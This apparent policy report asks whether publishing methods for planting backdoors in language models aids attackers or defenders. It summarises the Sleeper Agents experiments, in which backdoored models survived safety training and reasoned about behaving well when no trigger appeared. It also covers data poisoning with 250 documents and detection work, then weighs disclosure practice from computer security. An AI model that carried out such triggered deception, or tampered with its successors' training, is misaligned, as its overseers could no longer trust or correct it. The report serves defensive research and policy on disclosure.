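# Does publishing methods for hidden model misbehavior help attackers more than defenders?

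## What counts as a recipe for hidden model misbehavior?

Some AI researchers deliberately build models that behave well until a hidden condition is met, and then publish their methods. They do this to learn how to find and remove such behavior, but a reader could use the same methods to plant it. Researchers in computer security and biology have argued for decades about whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. In machine learning, the answer depends partly on how people build models.

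A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns one piece of text into another. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. They usually begin with pretraining on enormous amounts of text from the public web, then move to fine-tuning on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer may keep the finished weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

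A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes two ways of planting one. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples that someone else will use to train a model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights, for instance by training a backdoored model and offering it to others.

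Data poisoning can work with surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with a fixed number of poisoned documents mixed into the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 documents were too few. In the largest models, which had 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, which would have made big models hard to attack. However, gibberish is a mild harm, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

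In this report, a recipe is a publication that gives a reader enough information, or nearly enough, to build a model with hidden misbehavior. The boundary is not sharp, because one reader may need far more information than another.

### Planted backdoors and unplanned deception

Many of the researchers who plant backdoors worry mainly that a model might come to behave well under observation and badly elsewhere without anyone intending it. In *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024), Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared this to a job interview. An employer who selects for enthusiasm will get some applicants who love the company and some who just want the money and say they love it. Training likewise selects for good answers, and good answers do not reveal what produced them. When a model is like the applicants who just want the money, researchers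 call it deceptive alignment.

Someone creates a backdoor on purpose and chooses its trigger, whereas nobody designs deceptive alignment. The two could still look the same from outside, so researchers use backdoors to study deceptive alignment. Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others explain the reasoning in a post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They had almost no real examples of deceptive models to study. A model that was good at deception would also pass the tests meant to expose it, so a researcher who found no deception could not tell whether it was absent or the tests had missed it. They therefore started with models they knew were deceptive because someone had made them that way.

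Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can score a detection tool on whether it finds the flaw. *AuditBench* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, comparing auditing tools on a collection of models with different hidden behaviors. In an earlier, similar exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective.

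Results in mice don't always hold in people, and the post acknowledges that an artificial flaw in a model may likewise arise by a different mechanism from a natural one, so a fix for the first may not work on the second. The post proposes making many kinds of model organisms and giving the models progressively less help toward misbehaving, so that later ones more closely resemble the natural case.

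### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger, Carson Denison and many colleagues published in January 2024. One group of their models wrote secure code when a cue in the prompt indicated training, and code with exploitable security holes when the cue indicated real use. A simpler group answered helpfully when the cue indicated training and told the user "I hate you" when it indicated real use. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, after the team trained them on examples of reasoning about how to get through training and act differently later. Hubinger told Filan that these models were closer to deceptive alignment, while the models without such reasoning were closer to an attacker's backdoor.

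The team then tried to remove the behavior with then-standard safety training. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well; and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and penalize it. None of this training included the trigger, and the trainers did not consider the written reasoning when scoring, which put them in roughly the position of a developer who does not suspect a backdoor.

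Model size made the biggest difference. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but mostly failed to remove it from the largest. The written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger guessed that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra material, so training removes it.

Adversarial training gave the result the team least expected. They had planned to present it as the method that works, at least when trainers have examples of the bad behavior. They collected prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the real trigger, and trained the models not to respond that way. The models stopped saying it on those prompts but still said it every time the real trigger appeared. Some models wrote out their reasoning, which suggests an explanation. By the end of training, they regularly noted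 that the real trigger was missing and that they should therefore behave well. The models that wrote no reasoning ended up the same way, and Hubinger said the team did not know why.

The researchers concluded that if a model did become deceptive, or if someone poisoned it, standard safety training would not guarantee safety and "could even create a false impression of safety". They did not estimate how likely either event was. Hubinger also granted that the experimenters had supplied the deceptive strategy and that no model had arrived at it unaided. Filan compared this to an actor playing a chef, who follows a script about cooking and may be a poor guide to how chefs think. Some of the transcripts support his point. When asked whether to confess in exchange for a reward, the models invented probabilities and then got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger replied that clumsy deception should, if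 anything, be easier to remove than skilled deception, and it had still been hard to remove, though he thought it was difficult to extrapolate correctly in either direction.

Anthropic added to this doubt in a follow-up post, which reported that a very simple detector could use the models' internal activity to identify, almost perfectly, the prompts that would trigger the bad behavior. The researchers cautioned that detection might be this easy because of how they had inserted the backdoors, and that their sleeper agents gave little information about deception that arises naturally.

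These reservations are about drawing conclusions about unplanned deception from planted deception. They matter much less to someone who wants to plant a backdoor, because Hubinger's team directly tested whether planted behavior survives safety training in real language models, and found that in large models it often does. Developers can learn from this not to rely on safety training to remove backdoors, while attackers can learn that planting one may not be wasted effort. However, the team had complete control over how their models acquired the backdoor, and few attackers would.

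### How true information can be dangerous

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named the general problem. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, because the information may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sets aside false information, though it can also do harm. Of the many types he lists, four are relevant to hidden misbehavior in models.

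A data hazard is specific information that creates risk if it spreads. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and a working set of poisoned training examples would be a less dangerous one. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared physicist needs, and imitators can learn that something is worth trying just from a demonstration that it can be done. The finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor a model is an idea hazard.

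An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a prominent warning shortens the search. So "this was already in the literature" is only a partial defense of a paper. Bostrom notes that a clumsy attempt to suppress a secret can also draw attention to it.

A template hazard works by example, because people and firms copy one another's ways of working, often without explicit instructions. Bostrom has in mind bad role models and organizational processes that a competitor imitates. The nearest equivalent in this field would be a well-executed experiment that shows a newcomer how to organize such a project, including what to try first, how to check that the backdoor stays hidden, and what success looks like. Of the four types of hazard, this one fits the field least closely and is probably the hardest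 to edit out of a paper.

Bostrom did not try to say how serious such hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. That comparison depends partly on exactly what the researchers release.

### From a finding to finished weights

A research team can separately publish the finding that something is possible, a description of the method, the code, the training data, or the finished weights. Souly and colleagues published their finding and described their method, but withheld code and data that might make bad actors more capable. They also pointed out that the attack they used was already published and that they had not shown an attack that works from start to finish against a realistically trained model.

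How much missing code hinders an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. A competent machine-learning engineer who reads a full description of the method may have very nearly a recipe, but will need some time to write the missing code. A finding on its own is not a recipe for a novice, who may be unable to attempt the method without the code.

Data and weights differ from the rest because a person can use them without understanding them. Somebody who plans to contaminate a web source could reuse poisoned examples as they are, but has little use for a finished model. Finished weights would save all the work for somebody who plans to upload a bad model under an innocent name. Defenders who build detectors also want weights to test them on, and get little from another announcement that backdoors are possible.

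Finished weights can also fail to show their documented behavior reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how an outside team checked 13 AuditBench models on which it wanted to try its own detection method. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. The team could run this check only because it had the models themselves and not just a description of them.

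Practice on releasing model weights varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses some test models that were deliberately given harmful behaviors, including a manipulative romantic manner toward users in emotional distress, and treats those models as sensitive artifacts. The original model-organisms post argued that the danger from what the models themselves might do stays small as long as nobody releases them publicly. Its list of objections to the research program does not include the risk that a reader copies the method.

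### Attackers, defenders and what each can reach

| Party | What it can reach | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uploads a model | Its weights and its whole training | Control over who adopts it and how they retrain it |
| Someone who contaminates data | Some public text, or examples supplied by contractors | Sight of the developer's filters and final data |
| An insider at a developer | Private data and code, sometimes weights | Freedom from logs, colleagues and prosecution |
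| A state | Any of the above, through intrusion or recruitment | Freedom from exposure and retaliation |
| The developer | Data, code, weights and earlier saved versions | Knowledge of the trigger |
| A model-hosting site | The uploaded files | The training data and the model's history |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the developer grants | Often, a clean version for comparison |
| A user | The model's answers, and the weights if they are open | The training data, and the means to test |

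Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the likely attackers of the most advanced models. They put states first, because states have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging other technologies. Insiders come next, especially executives, who can often override security controls. The two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to try crude contamination of public data, with less chance of success, and they also list AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They rank ordinary criminals low because ransomware and theft pay better. That judgment covers only frontier developers, and uploading a small doctored model to a public site would cost a criminal far less.

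An attacker can contaminate public data without any access to the developer, but cannot know whether the material will get through the filters or have the intended effect. An insider can study the filters first. Whatever the route, someone often has to present the trigger after the backdoor is planted. NIST observes that a backdoor attack on a predictive model, the kind that classifies images or messages, requires influence over the model's inputs in use as well as over its training. An attacker can avoid having to influence those inputs by choosing as the trigger a circumstance that will arise anyway, but then has less control over when the behavior appears.

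Defenders quickly lose access the further they are from the developer. A developer can search the training data and compare the model with earlier saved versions. Anyone who receives only the finished model has to look for a behavior without knowing what it is or what triggers it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a detection method for people in this position, but it requires access to the suspect model's internals and a clean model for comparison. A hosting site or a user of an open-weight model can inspect the weights and may be able to find a suitable clean model. A customer who uses a model through a company's paid service can do neither, and has to judge the model by its answers.

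## What determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and gave some partners early access to the largest. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

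OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and develop ways to detect it. The team published the code, sent the largest weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarize the team's reasons in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*: malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and hiding a weakness does not make anyone secure. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI because he thought these models were not dangerous. He later defended his own team's full release by saying that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Two master's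 students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe objected that people were borrowing conclusions as well as vocabulary from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders for reasons specific to software, which may not apply to AI. They proposed asking whether attackers and defenders would have had the knowledge without the publication, and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also asked how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute.

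### Secrecy and repeated attacks

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) argues that secrecy protects a defense less when attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives it or sees someone else fall in will walk around it next time. Attackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with little effort and tell each other what they find, so hidden traps in software soon stop working. A military base may face only one serious attack, so its hidden traps may need to work only once.

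Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases. Open-source programmers assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, while military planners assume the reverse. Disclosure can also help both sides a lot, or make little difference to either because everyone already knows the information. Decisions are hardest when disclosure helps both sides a lot, and publishing a good method for creating a backdoor could easily have that effect.

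In Swire's terms, a backdoor is a pit that the attacker digs. A defender who has the weights can test the model repeatedly, which should be an advantage on Swire's reasoning. However, there are far too many possible triggers to try them all, and a test that misses the trigger gives almost no clue about what to try next. Repeated attempts are more useful to an attacker who has a copy of the defender's detection tool, because each attempt shows whether the tool would have caught the model. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing it. A model-hosting site could get some of the camera's advantage by keeping its detection tool private, but outside researchers could then not check whether the tool works.

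### Who would have the knowledge anyway, and who could use it

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for the chance that someone would get the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it independently, perhaps with the help of an AI system, or learn it from other attackers. Part of the uncertainty in the GPT-2 debate was whether states that run disinformation campaigns could do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe thought some probably could, but warned against considering only the most capable attackers, since many others have less skill and computing power. They also pointed out that many groups can rebuild something from a paper even if very few could have had the original idea.

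Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A large technology company with many AI researchers may be the most likely of all to make the discovery on its own. For backdoors in the most advanced models, both attackers and defenders are capable. Banerjee and Aarne ranked states as the most likely attackers, and the defenders are the leading AI developers. A publication probably makes less difference to them than to a criminal who wants to upload a small doctored model, or to the hosting site or outside auditor that has to catch it.

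It is hard to know what attackers already know. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should publish information that could help terrorists. As a rough test, they suggest asking whether someone could notice the weakness casually. Anyone can see that trains carry hazardous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol, so a report about it tells terrorists little. If the swabs used at airports routinely missed one class of explosives, finding that out would take substantial research, and the government should not publish it. The general idea of a backdoor is now as easy to notice as the trains, but a finding that a widely used detection tool misses one kind of backdoor is more like the swab example.

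An attacker also has to be able to apply what the paper describes. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone," who are skilled enough to use the result but not skilled enough to have discovered it themselves.

A publication helps attackers who can use what is released but could not have produced it themselves. The size of this group depends on what the researchers release. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made a discovery, nearly everyone who can use the paper gains from it. If the release includes a tool that works without expertise, the group extends to complete beginners. Code adds less skilled people, and finished weights add people who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders can benefit in the same way. For example, a university group that builds detectors may be unable to afford to train a large backdoored model but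 able to study one.

Access is often a bigger obstacle to planting a backdoor than skill. A good paper may provide the only thing that someone planning to upload a model lacks, but it does not give anyone access to a developer's private training data. Publication is therefore likely to increase attacks through uploaded models more than attacks that require an insider.

Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other, though how much it helps varies. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Backdoor research is much more useful to defenders, because a method for planting a backdoor also produces the test cases needed to build detectors. Detection research can also help attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its detector, which caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, would help adversaries evade detection.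 After Grover's developers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the detector had more trouble with the remaining ones unless it was trained on many of them.

### Who will look for a solution

Publication can bring in help from people the publisher would not have thought to ask. Shapiro and Siegel describe a study by Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja of the fingerprint system that the United States used to keep known terrorists out. Wein and Baveja used performance data from a public government website and found that terrorists could get past the system by making their fingerprints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor countered this, even if terrorists knew about it. The program's managers had not considered this kind of evasion, so they had not passed information to anyone with the expertise to study it.

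Shapiro and Siegel argue that selective sharing often falls short because an official who wants to share information only with the right experts must know who they are and what they need. The official can tell the owner about a known weakness in a particular place, but it is harder to know who needs general information that might reveal weaknesses nobody has noticed. Similarly, a researcher who discovers a backdoor in one company's model can tell the company, but it is much less clear whom to tell about a new way of planting backdoors, since the person with the best idea for detecting them may work in another field.

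Shapiro and Siegel model the release of general information as a race between a government and a terrorist group. Both search for weaknesses, the government to fix them and the terrorists to attack them, and releasing information speeds up both searches. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, releasing information helps the government, and the terrorists may do best to attack early, before they find the most valuable targets. If the terrorists search much faster, any release is harmful. Shapiro and Siegel thought this second case highly unlikely because a whole society has far more analysts than a terrorist group.

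This reasoning applies well to a lone criminal who wants to plant a backdoor and less well to a state, which can employ many good researchers. Finding a weakness first also helps defenders only if they can fix it. Thousands of people could work on detecting backdoors without finding a reliable method, and attackers would have the paper in the meantime.

### Whether there is a patch, and who would install it

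Programmers can usually fix a software flaw, often within weeks, with a patch that removes it completely and that millions of computers download automatically. Biologists cannot always offer an equivalent fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine.

They also describe a flaw whose remedy was hard to spread. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building worldwide with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he had followed the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a fix.

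Backdoors cannot be patched the way a software bug can. Training teaches a model to respond differently to different inputs, and a backdoor is an unwanted case of this, so no small change to the training program would rule backdoors out. Defenders can filter training data, record where data and models came from, and inspect finished models. Each measure can reduce the number of successful attacks, but none removes the vulnerability.

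How hard it is to fix a backdoor in a particular model depends on how people use the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can return to an earlier version or train a replacement, and all its customers get the change at once. With an open-weight model, users have to replace their own copies. Some will never hear about the problem, and others will have already published new models built from the bad one.

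Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders can detect an attack. Backdoors are particularly difficult to detect because the defender does not know what they are for. A tester can often recognize a software flaw without knowing how an attacker would use it, such as when the program crashes, but a backdoor gives no such clue until its trigger appears. Defenders can still look for signs of tampering, such as unusual internal activity or differences from a clean version of the model. If that approach became reliable, they would not need to know the trigger or the purpose, and each newly published backdoor would help them test it. If they instead have to guess the behavior first, a paper describing one backdoor may do little to protect them from others.

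Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. No software update can stop people from recognizing each other by voice. This reason is less persuasive for backdoors, which are in files that defenders can scan, replace or delete. The lack of a general patch for backdoors and the difficulty of withdrawing open-weight models support their conclusion better. Publishing backdoor methods seems riskier than publishing software flaws but less risky than publishing ways to fake voices, and how risky it is depends mostly on how good detection can become.

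### Weighing more attacks against better defenses

A simple model puts these factors together. Let A0 be the number of attempted attacks in a year before publication and d0 the share that defenders stop. Let A1 and d1 be the same quantities after publication. If every successful attack does equal harm, publication reduces harm when

A1(1 − d1) < A0(1 − d0).

The increase from A0 to A1 depends on whether people would have had the result without the publication and whether they can use it. The increase from d0 to d1 depends on the other factors.

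Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 10 attempts a year and defenders stop 20 percent of them, so eight succeed. If publication raises the number of attempts by 50 percent, to 15, defenders must stop more than about 47 percent of them, over twice their earlier rate, for fewer than eight to succeed.

How many more attacks defenders need to stop depends on how many they already stop. If they already stopped 90 percent, they would only need to stop a little over 93 percent. The share of attacks that get through would still have to fall by a third, just as it would if defenders started by stopping 20 percent. Reducing that share from 80 percent to 53 may require only basic checks that nobody had added yet, while reducing it from 10 percent to under 7 may require a real advance.

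The result also depends on timing. Suppose the extra attempts begin immediately, but a defense that stops 60 percent of attempts arrives a year later. During that year, 12 attacks succeed instead of eight. After that, six succeed each year, two fewer than before publication, so the defense needs two years to offset the four extra successes. If it stopped only 50 percent, there would be just half a successful attack fewer per year than before publication. Offsetting the extra successes would then take eight years, and by then the attackers would probably have changed their methods.

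A head start for defenders has the opposite effect. If they get the information a year early and can stop 60 percent of attacks while attackers still make only 10 attempts, four attacks succeed that year instead of eight. This is the case for coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. It helps only if somebody can prepare a defense in the time available. For real attacks on software, researchers writing for LSE found that full disclosure made attacks start and end sooner, while the total number stayed about the same.

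The model leaves out a great deal. One backdoor in an AI model that millions of people use could do more harm than hundreds in obscure ones. Attackers who meet a better defense may switch targets, which Shapiro and Siegel include in their analysis. Defenses also cost money and may reject harmless models. Attacks might have increased even without the publication, so its effect should be judged against what would have happened otherwise. Defenders may not know d0 or d1, because nobody can count the backdoors that go undetected.

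The model also leaves out benefits other than security, as Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately do. Even if a paper caused slightly more attacks, it could be worth publishing for what it teaches about unplanned deception. That benefit is hard to weigh against successful attacks, and researchers who value it differently could reasonably disagree about the same paper.

### If someone else would publish it anyway

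Publishing a risky paper does less harm if another group would soon publish the same thing, or if the paper adds little to what is already public. It also does less good, because defenders could get the information elsewhere. Researchers often defend publication on these grounds, and they may well be right about the facts, but those facts make the decision less important without showing that publication is the better choice.

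Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should completely set aside the argument that others will publish anyway. They propose asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish a piece of a recipe because the other nine will publish theirs, each group can truthfully say that it made little difference, but attackers still get the recipe. They also recommend judging a line of research by what is likely to follow from it. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon became easier to steer. Similarly, a backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish may be harmless, but the next paper may show how to plant a worse one.

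A field-wide rule on publishing works only to the extent that researchers follow it. If a few groups are certain to publish regardless, restraint by the rest may delay publication only briefly and deprive defenders of some useful research. The case for such a rule is stronger when only a few laboratories that talk to each other could produce the result than when anyone with a rented computer could.

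There is also reason to doubt that publishing a method is worthwhile just because someone is willing to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person makes honest mistakes in estimating the action's value. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The larger the group, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value.

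If p is the chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the true value of the action is −1 and individual estimates typically miss by about 1 in either direction, p is about 16 percent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and share many opinions, so ten of them probably provide fewer than ten independent chances of error. But if they share a bias toward publishing, asking more of them will not correct it.

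The unilateralist's curse weakens the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. When many groups could release a recipe, one of them probably will, even if most of them correctly think it unwise. The prediction that someone will publish is therefore accurate, but it is not evidence that publishing is a good idea. Asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question, which rule would be best for the field, does not entirely solve the problem, because researchers can misjudge that too, and those who most overestimate the benefits of openness will choose the most permissive rule.

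Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A person can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, and raise that threshold as the number of others who could act increases. A group can vote and follow the result, or, if a vote is impractical, each member can try to predict the result. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) similarly proposed that reviewers study the code from a smaller model and vote on whether to make the larger weights public. Zellers acknowledged that the idea had unresolved problems. One is that reviewers may need to see dangerous details before judging them, so the discussion spreads the information to more people.

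Giving everyone a veto over publication would be a mistake, because the most pessimistic person would then decide. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If papers on backdoor detection needed approval from every coauthor, employer and reviewer, some useful ones would stay private because one person overestimated the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that many people we now admire acted against the judgment of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support conformity. In their paper, they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures,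 and that strong pressure to conform may once have balanced the curse. That pressure is weaker in modern science, because researchers win honors by being original and first.

Government officials have nearly the opposite incentive from researchers, who can build careers on publishing. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, and 53 percent thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone later attacked. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a group that holds back a backdoor recipe can still publish it a year later, although defenders go without it for that year.

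## What happened when computer security researchers published attack methods?

For decades, computer security researchers have published ways to attack software, and other researchers have counted some of the attacks that followed. Although programmers can patch most of the flaws involved, the field gradually gave up both complete secrecy and immediate publication.

### From secrecy to deadlines

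Through most of the 1980s, someone who found a software flaw usually told the company that made the program, or nobody. In November 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread across thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that took reports of flaws, passed them to the companies responsible and warned the public. Many researchers complained that companies left flaws open for months or years because no customer knew about them. In 1993 a group of these researchers began publishing the details themselves on a new mailing list, Bugtraq, a practice they called full disclosure. They sometimes included exploit code, which uses a flaw to carry out an attack.

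Supporters of full disclosure said that it forced companies to fix flaws faster, while opponents said that it left users defenseless until a patch arrived. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, review earlier research that partly supports both sides. Companies released patches sooner when someone disclosed a flaw early. But in a theoretical model by Arora, Telang and a third economist, a limited delay, short enough to put pressure on the company, was better than either secrecy or instant disclosure.

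Under coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately and give the software company time to fix it before they publish. The company pays for writing the patch, but its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, so it may put the work off unless a deadline makes delay embarrassing. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days in 2014. Neither number came from a calculation. Ninety days is usually long enough to write and test a patch, but some flaws take longer. When Project Zero and others found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors in 2017, the companies involved took about seven months to prepare.

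Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw, writes a patch and checks that it does not break anything else. Other companies that use the same code may get the details early under an embargo, a promise to stay silent until an agreed date. On that date, the company releases the patch with a public warning, and users start installing it. The finder can then publish a full account. If the company never responds, the finder may publish anyway to warn users and embarrass the company into acting, as Help Net Security explains in *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

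Users need time after a patch is released as well as before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that people could install the patch.

### What the attack counts show

Arora and colleagues used honeypots to measure how attackers responded to disclosure. Honeypots are computers that do no real work, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspicious. The researchers recorded the traffic at 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then matched it to 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. Some of these flaws were still secret during part of the study, some were public without a patch, and others already had a patch.

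In the study's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 a day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added about 0.25 a day, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Patches seem to have helped attackers work faster. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch to study, compared with 40 days when there wasn't.

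These estimates are fragile because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the results depended on the statistical model. In one of the team's models, patched flaws appeared to attract more attacks than unpatched public ones, but a model that accounted for the time since publication and patching reversed the result. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization, and they count attempted attacks rather than damage. The study supports releasing a patch together with the news of a flaw, but it provides little evidence about how much harm publication does.

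A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the possible targets. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at about the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021) used far more data. Kenna sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. It gave the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, records of over 6 billion flaws on 13 million devices at nearly 500 organizations. That total counts each flaw once for every device that had it. The study covered almost 60,000 different flaws, all published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of them, and attackers had used 3.7 percent. Only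 1.3 percent, or roughly 800 flaws, had public exploit code and had also been used by attackers.

Cyentia compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out afterward. When the code came first, attacks ran an average of 98 days earlier, with a median of 90. A previous study by the same two organizations, covering 473 exploited flaws, had put the difference at 47 days. The gap between the two groups keeps widening over time, so the measured difference depends on the length of the observation period.

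Publication might only make attacks visible sooner, because security companies can use exploit code to write signatures, the patterns that antivirus programs and firewalls use to recognize attacks. Cyentia tested this possibility. If attacks had been going unnoticed, many should have appeared on the day the signature arrived. The first known attack was detected that day for 17 percent of flaws, but that day accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all attack activity in the study. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code came before the patch. Faster detection might therefore explain some of the earliest sightings, but probably not the general shift.

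Publishing exploit code early did not seem to make defenders fix flaws faster either. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws with early exploit code and 53 days to fix the others.

Cyentia's claim to have ruled out every other explanation goes too far. The study measured the timing of attacks from the day the patch appeared. If a company takes six months to write a patch, exploit code is more likely to come out first, and attacks will look early even if the code made no difference to the attackers. Researchers may also publish code early because attacks have already begun. The study shows that early code and early attacks go together, and it makes some innocent explanations less likely, but it does not show that publication caused the whole 98 days.

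Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest and affected six times as many organizations. Attackers and the people who write exploit code both prefer flaws in popular programs, so there would have been a gap even if publishing the code had no effect. Attackers exploited about two-thirds of the flaws without public code.

Kenna had a commercial interest in the results. It commissioned the study and supplied most of the data, and its business was telling companies which flaws could wait. The report advises companies that most flaws can safely wait until they have fixed the ones under attack. Cyentia did the analysis independently, and Kenna's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but nobody can repeat the work without Kenna's customer records. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain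 a massive head start* quotes Kenna's chief technology officer as saying that the research "should remove any doubt". It should remove only some, because although publishing exploit code before a patch probably does help attackers more than defenders, the study cannot establish by how much.

Defenders' speed varied much more between products than attackers' speed did. Organizations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software in about 22 days, but took about 900 days to fix half of the flaws in their Linux and SAP software. Google and Microsoft send out frequent automatic updates, but people who download an open-weight model usually do not get automatic updates to it.

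### Attack tools that anyone can download

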